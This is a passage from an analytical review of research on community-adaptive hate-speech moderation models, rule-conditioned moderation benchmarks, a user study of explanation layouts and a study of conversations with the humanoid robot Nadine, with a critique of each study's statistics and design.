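| Misogyny | 56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.002 |

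The scores appear to average two results, one for edits in the class and one for edits outside it. This would explain why F1 for Swear was only 0.35 when precision and recall were both 0.51. If so, a recall of about 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the adapter trained only on Slack had learned nothing useful about swearing on Wikipedia. It treated sexual terms as signs of swearing and flagged edits from other classes. The Slack data contained only examples of swearing, so the counterexamples presumably came from the other two data sets, and the adapter may have partly learned to recognise the style of Slack messages. Further training on Wikipedia edits raised F1 to 0.88, but training on Wikipedia edits alone gave 0.85.

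Borrowed data also added little for Sexual Harassment, which had the most Wikipedia examples. It helped most with Misogyny. When trained on Wikipedia alone, the adapter had a recall of 0.51 and found almost none of the misogynistic edits, but with borrowed data it found about half. For Racism, recall rose from 0.77 to 0.98, which implies that the adapter went from finding just over half of the racist edits to nearly all of them, though there were only 32. Precision did not improve for Racism, which the thesis attributes to differences in the wording of racist abuse between the two datasets and to a shortage of Wikipedia examples from which to learn those differences.

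A $p$-value of 0.002 is the lowest possible with ten runs and means that data from other communities helped in every run. The paper reports significant gains everywhere except for Sexual Harassment and the precision of Racism, but in its results the gains in recall for Swear ($p = 0.065$) and F1 for Racism also miss the 0.05 threshold.

Some of the improvement may have come from extra training, because adapters that started on source data went through two rounds of training, one more than those trained only on Wikipedia. The team did not test adapters trained for two rounds on Wikipedia. The comparison for Misogyny seems especially to overstate the benefit of source data, because LaMAL's DistilBERT had reached a recall of 58 percent on that class without any data from other communities.

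The word scores show that the LGBTQIA+ Attack adapter relied heavily on sexual swear words before it was trained on Wikipedia. After training, those words mattered less and "gay" mattered more. This change suits a test set made up entirely of hate speech, where the word often marks the target of an attack. Across Wikipedia, however, the word also appears in biographies and articles on law and history, and an adapter that relies on it could flag harmless edits to them.

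### Models that take the rules as input

RoBERTa and DistilBERT are small by 2026 standards, and CAL's results come from an earlier stage of the field. The bigger change since then is that many systems receive the community's written rule along with the comment, whereas CAL has to infer the norm from labelled violations.

*CPL-NoViD* (He, May and Lerman, 2024) trains a language model, T5, to answer a yes-or-no question containing the name of a Reddit community, one of its rules and a conversation. On 52,000 conversations, the method reached an average F1 of 78.2 percent, barely above the 77.8 percent of a T5 system that used an older way of handling the conversation. It was more useful in communities left out of training, where it did better in three cases out of four, with 79 percent against 70 on r/Games. When He and colleagues left out a whole type of rule, F1 on that type ranged from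 62 to 78 percent and was lowest for rules on content, such as bans on low-quality posts, because each community defines quality differently.

CPL-NoViD checks one rule at a time. *Asking For It* (2026), by Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, presents ModQ, which takes a community's full list of rules and picks the one that a comment breaks. A community that rewrites its rules can give ModQ the new text without retraining it. For Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit, the team recovered the rules as they stood when moderators removed each comment. ModQ's multiple-choice version outperformed CPL-NoViD, even on communities and rules absent from its training data, where its own performance fell. It runs on a model small enough for volunteers to use.

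A change in view about what counts as a violation can now be made by changing a model's instructions, whereas in FeDAL's experiment it took 555 relabelled edits. *GMP* (2026), a test for moderation models, lists what is permitted and what is forbidden, and instructs the model to accept any text that contains only permitted violations. Reddit is bringing this approach into everyday use with its Rules Hub. According to Android Authority (2026), the tool uses large language models to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a community's rule, and moderators choose whether the tool flags or removes suspected violations. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities before a wider release.

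A written rule does not settle how a community interprets it. For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected 13,371 violations from 1,989 Reddit communities and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that moderators had left alone. Models had to name the broken rule or answer that there was none. Always answering "none" would score 50 percent. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, scored about 58 percent when given the rules and the surrounding discussion. It scored 69 percent on civility but only 43 percent on low-effort posts and 44 percent on relevance.

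The scoring is strict. In one example, a member of a forum about Santa Monica accused another of working for a company involved in a local dispute. The forum has a rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 correctly detected a violation but got no credit because it chose the rule on respecting others. Even so, the weak results on vague local rules support the premise of the doctorate, that a norm's wording leaves much of its meaning for the community to decide.

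Labelled examples therefore remain useful, though a system no longer has to be trained on them. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take rules in plain language and return a choice or a probability. Before each decision, the system could look up the five most similar earlier cases and show the model how moderators had decided them. These precedents generally helped Jev pick the right rule, even when the list of possible answers stayed the same. They often changed how frequently Laya flagged posts without making it better at telling violations from acceptable posts. Such a system could add a member's correction to its stored cases and use it in the next similar decision without retraining. Mazzoni and Failla did not test what happens when a community changes its mind but the old precedents remain.

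## Studies with people: explanations of hate speech and a humanoid robot

FeDAL, LaMAL and CAL all rely on members to read explanations and correct mistakes, but experiments with stored labels and simulated feedback could not test whether people would do this. In *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (2024), Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer showed 114 people explanations from CAL and measured whether the explanations changed how they judged racist and misogynistic sentences.

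Earlier research, which the paper reviews, had mixed results. Arora and colleagues asked people to study a program that detects fake hotel reviews. Explanations of single reviews did not help them predict the program's output on new ones, but a general overview of the words it relied on helped them edit a review to lower the program's confidence. Chu and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how accurately people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help. Radensky and colleagues found that people best understood how a recommender system could improve when they saw explanations of single recommendations together with a general explanation of the system.

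### Three layouts and 20 sentences

The Barcelona team tested three layouts, all based on word scores from Integrated Gradients. The local layout highlights words in the sentence, in green if they count towards the class and in red if they count against it, with a deeper shade for a stronger effect. The list layout shows the words with the highest total scores across the adapter's training data, to give an overview of what the community currently considers misogynistic or racist. The list describes the class as a whole, so it cannot explain how the model classified a particular sentence. The combined layout shows the highlighted sentence and then the list.

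Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The team assigned them at random to three groups of 38, one for each layout, with the same mix of gender and ethnicity in each group. It recruited only black or white men and women, because earlier research suggested that women identify misogyny more often than men and that black and white people perceive racism differently. The team paid £13 an hour, £4 above the site's recommended rate, to compensate for the hateful material. It replaced six people who failed the attention checks.

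All three groups judged the same 20 sentences, ten classified as racism and ten as misogyny, in random order. For each sentence, participants rated how far they agreed with the classification on a seven-point scale, then saw the explanation and rated their agreement again. This produced 40 answers per person and 4,560 in all. Because even the first question named the class, the study measured what the word scores add to a classification people already know, but did not test whether the classification itself sways them.

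The design allows two comparisons. The within-subject part compares the same people's ratings with and without an explanation, and the between-subject part compares the three groups with one another. For both, the team used a generalized additive model, which estimates a rating as a sum of separate contributions:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{treat}x_{treat} + \beta_{dem}x_{dem} + \alpha_{user}x_{user} + \alpha_{sent}x_{sent}$$

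The terms after the starting value $\beta_0$ stand for the effects of the layout, the participant's gender and ethnicity, and the individual participant and sentence. Suppose the starting value is 4. A participant who judges strictly might add 1, a mild sentence might subtract 2, and a layout with no influence would add 0, for an estimate of 3. Models of this kind can also fit curves, for instance to the effect of age, but every factor here is a category and contributes a single number. Some people give high ratings to everything, and some sentences are more blatant than others. Without the terms for participants and sentences, these differences could look like an effect of the layout.

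### No significant effect

None of the layouts had a significant effect. The 95 percent intervals in the table follow from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | $p$-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local layout vs no explanation | −0.22 | 0.63 | 0.72 | −1.46 to 1.02 |
| List vs no explanation | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 | −1.19 to 1.16 |
| Combined layout vs no explanation | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.98 | −1.32 to 1.28 |
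| List vs combined layout | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.95 | −0.66 to 0.62 |
| Local vs combined layout | −0.26 | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.90 to 0.38 |

By contrast, the individual participants and sentences had highly significant effects. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues conclude that explanations do not influence people's views of racism and misogyny. They suggest that participants either had firm views already or agreed with the model from the start.

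The statistics do not support so strong a conclusion. A $p$-value of 0.98 means that an estimate at least this far from zero would be very common if the layout had no effect. It does not mean that "no effect" is 98 percent likely, and a real effect anywhere in the interval could easily produce the same data. The intervals are also wide. The estimates are probably on an underlying scale of agreement and not in questionnaire points, so they are hard to translate into answers, but they can be compared with the estimated gap between men and women. To reach significance in the within-subject part, an explanation would have had to shift ratings two to three times as far as that gap.

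The team chose its sample size to detect a large effect. It took the expected size from an earlier study of explanations and trust, where Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.84. For a 95 percent chance of detecting such a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 1.645)^2}{d^2}$$

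people. This gives 37, and the exact calculation gives 38. For a medium effect, with $d = 0.5$, the same formula requires about 104 people per group, and for a small one, with $d = 0.2$, about 650. Groups of 38 would detect a medium effect a little under 60 percent of the time and a small one about 14 percent of the time. Word highlighting on sentences that are already blatantly hateful seems more likely to have a small effect than a large one.

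The within-subject part should have been more sensitive, since the same person rated the same sentence twice, but its standard errors are about twice as large as those of the between-subject part. This is probably because the analysis counted each sentence as two unrelated sentences, one with an explanation and one without. The sentence term has 19 reference degrees of freedom in the between-subject part, as expected for 20 sentences, but 38 in the within-subject part, which would fit 40. If the sentences were counted this way, the analysis lost the advantage of the paired design. The team published its data and code, so other researchers could check this and compare the paired ratings directly.

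Even a precise estimate of the average effect could miss an influence, because increases and decreases in ratings can cancel out. If an explanation raised the ratings of ten sentences by one point and lowered those of the other ten by one point, the average effect would be zero. The paper does not report how many ratings changed. Participants had also just given an answer when they saw the explanation, and some may have repeated that answer to be consistent.

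The same caution applies to gender. Men gave lower ratings than women in every analysis, and the difference was close to significant in the analysis of all 114 participants ($p = 0.08$). The model also pooled misogyny with racism, which would dilute any gender difference found only for misogyny.

If the system's explanations shifted members' labels towards its own output, the feedback loop would partly train it on opinions it had shaped, and a mistake could become the community's accepted view. The study found no sign of such a shift, but it was too small to rule it out.

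### What the comments show

The study's more positive conclusion comes from the participants' comments. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues discussed 13 of the 114 comments and found most of the others irrelevant to their question. Five of the 13 were about the questionnaire's design, four about familiarity with hate speech, and four about the model's accuracy.

One participant wrote that the scores mostly confirmed what they already thought. The exceptions were a few sentences, such as one about "royal strippers", that seemed to belong in a history book but that the model rated as worse. Another found the highlighting "strangely unfocused" in places. A third pointed out that the model had not highlighted "big lipped" and had failed to detect its racial meaning. The team suspects that the model misses such terms because they appear rarely in its training data, perhaps only once, which is plausible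 given how few racist edits Wikipedia supplied.

The team concludes from these comments that explanations prompt people to correct the model when they disagree with it, and that explanations reveal weaknesses that recall and precision do not. The second claim is well supported, because a reader immediately noticed that the model had overlooked "big lipped" in a sentence it classified correctly for other reasons. A test score would not show this omission.

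The evidence for the first claim is thin. Some participants mentioned problems without being specifically asked to look for any, which is encouraging, but only four comments were about accuracy. Nobody could correct a label, and the team did not retrain the model on the participants' comments. Some of the objections would also be hard to use. CAL learns from labels on whole sentences, so if it has classified a sentence as racist, a member who objects only to the highlighting has no label to change. To learn from such a comment, the system would need another kind of feedback, such as having members mark the offending words themselves.

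The participants also did not belong to the community whose norms they were judging, and nobody had blocked anything they wrote. A member whose edit the system has just rejected has more reason to study the explanation and to dispute it.

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues propose future work in a setting where people have weaker opinions, such as online meetings with norms about their length and how many messages participants send. They expect newcomers there to adapt more readily to what the explanation describes as normal. This would make explanations more useful to newcomers, but the system would also be more likely to influence the opinions it is supposed to learn.

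### Nadine and the uncanny valley

The research in Geneva examines how people feel about a robot that looks human. The robot, Nadine, has lifelike skin and hair and is modelled on Nadia Magnenat-Thalmann, the founder of MIRALab. It perceives people through cameras and microphones, and 27 channels control the movements of its face and upper body. According to Magnenat-Thalmann's *Pioneering the research in Social Robots*, Nadine dates from 2013, was created in Japan and Singapore, and has been at the University of Geneva since 2022. In a Singapore home for elderly people, it ran bingo games and played songs on request.

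Nadine also spent several months at an insurance company in Singapore, where it answered customers' questions alongside human employees. Mishra, Ramanathan and colleagues (2019) surveyed customers there for *Can a Humanoid Robot be part of the Organizational Workforce?* The feedback was largely positive, but it came only from customers who chose to fill in the survey. Kim and colleagues, who also studied Nadine in customer service, found that too much human likeness could put customers off.

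This second finding fits the "uncanny valley", which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. People tend to like robots more as they become more human-like, but a robot that looks almost human can seem eerie. Some designers avoid the problem by making their robots look obviously artificial.

Kang and colleagues kept Nadine's human face and tried to improve the conversation. An earlier version used a chatbot that matched what people said to handwritten patterns and gave the corresponding reply. The new version used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model that is now well out of date. For each question, the model decided whether to look up Nadine's background in a store of documents, search the web for current information or answer directly. For the experiment, the team switched off Nadine's simulated emotions and long-term memory so that these would not affect people's reactions.

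The robot sat in the lobby of a University of Geneva building, behind barriers that gave each participant some privacy. Students first rated how pleasant, creepy and approachable it seemed from its appearance alone. They then talked to it in English or French, about anything and for as long as they liked. Sessions lasted from two to 18 minutes, with an average of about six. Afterwards, the students repeated the three ratings, judged the conversation and described any moments of discomfort.

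The paper gives three different numbers of participants and does not explain the discrepancy. The number is 80 in the abstract, 58 in the introduction and 68 in the description of the method, although the English and French conversations listed there add up to 80. The statistical results fit a sample of 68 (46 women and 22 men, aged 18 to 34). If 12 people took part but were left out of the analysis, the reason matters, because those who disliked the robot may have been more likely to leave the second questionnaire unfinished.

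| Average rating | Before | After | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.90 | 3.71 | 0.83 |
| Creepy | 3.46 | 2.91 | −0.39 |
| Approachable | 3.22 | 3.85 | 0.55 |

All three changes were significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in individual ratings by size and compares the increases with the decreases. Creepiness, the measure closest to the uncanny valley, changed least. The standard deviation of its ratings rose from 0.95 to 1.21, so students disagreed more about how creepy Nadine was after talking to it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some students remained uncomfortable.

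The larger problem is that the study had no control group, so it cannot show that the language model caused the improvement in the students' impressions. Six minutes with the robot may have made it seem less strange, whatever it said. The students may also have felt that they should give a kinder rating the second time, after a friendly chat in front of researchers. A fairer test would randomly assign some students to talk to Nadine with its old chatbot and others to sit with it for the same time while it said little. If creepiness ratings fell just as much in those groups, the quality of the conversation would not be the cause.

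The sample probably favoured the robot too. The researchers chose the lobby so that people could approach Nadine naturally, which meant that those who found it most disturbing could walk past, although the paper describes the recruitment as random. Dos Santos's early study of Sony's robot dog had the same weakness. Kang and colleagues list their reliance on students, short conversations and self-reported ratings as limitations, and suggest that later studies could also track gaze or signs of emotional arousal.

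### What makes people want to keep talking

The team also used multiple linear regression to estimate how much willingness to continue the conversation rose with each of its rated qualities while the others stayed the same. A one-point higher rating for interestingness went with 0.60 points more willingness ($p < 0.001$), and one for naturalness with 0.31 points more ($p = 0.015$). The association with human-likeness, 0.22 points, was not statistically significant ($p = 0.095$). The reported test statistic implies that the three ratings together account for about 58 percent of the variation in willingness.

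Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should make a robot's conversation fluent and interesting before trying to imitate human speech. The advice is sensible, and the students found Nadine much more interesting (4.03 on average) than human-like (2.72). But the regression is weak evidence that human-likeness matters less than naturalness. The estimates of 0.22 and 0.31 are close, and in a sample this small, one can narrowly miss significance and the other narrowly reach it without any real difference between them. The two qualities are also hard to separate, because a conversation that seems natural will often seem human.

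The result also does not show that a more interesting conversation would make people want to continue. The students gave all four ratings in one questionnaire, minutes after they had finished talking, and anyone who had enjoyed the experience would tend to score everything highly. To test for a cause, the team would have to vary how interesting the robot's conversation was and see who stayed longer.

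A later paper seems to present the same research with a different emphasis. Magnenat Thalmann lists *Affective and Conversational Predictors of Re-Engagement in Human–Robot Interactions*, by the same four researchers, as due to appear in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2026. The new title no longer mentions the uncanny valley, which suits the evidence better. Ratings from a single group can show which factors are associated with wanting to continue, but not that a language model made the robot less eerie.

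Freitas dos Santos has also worked on teenagers' perceptions and ideas of AI robots, in the article *From Sci-Fi to reality*, which appeared in *The Visual Computer* in October 2025.
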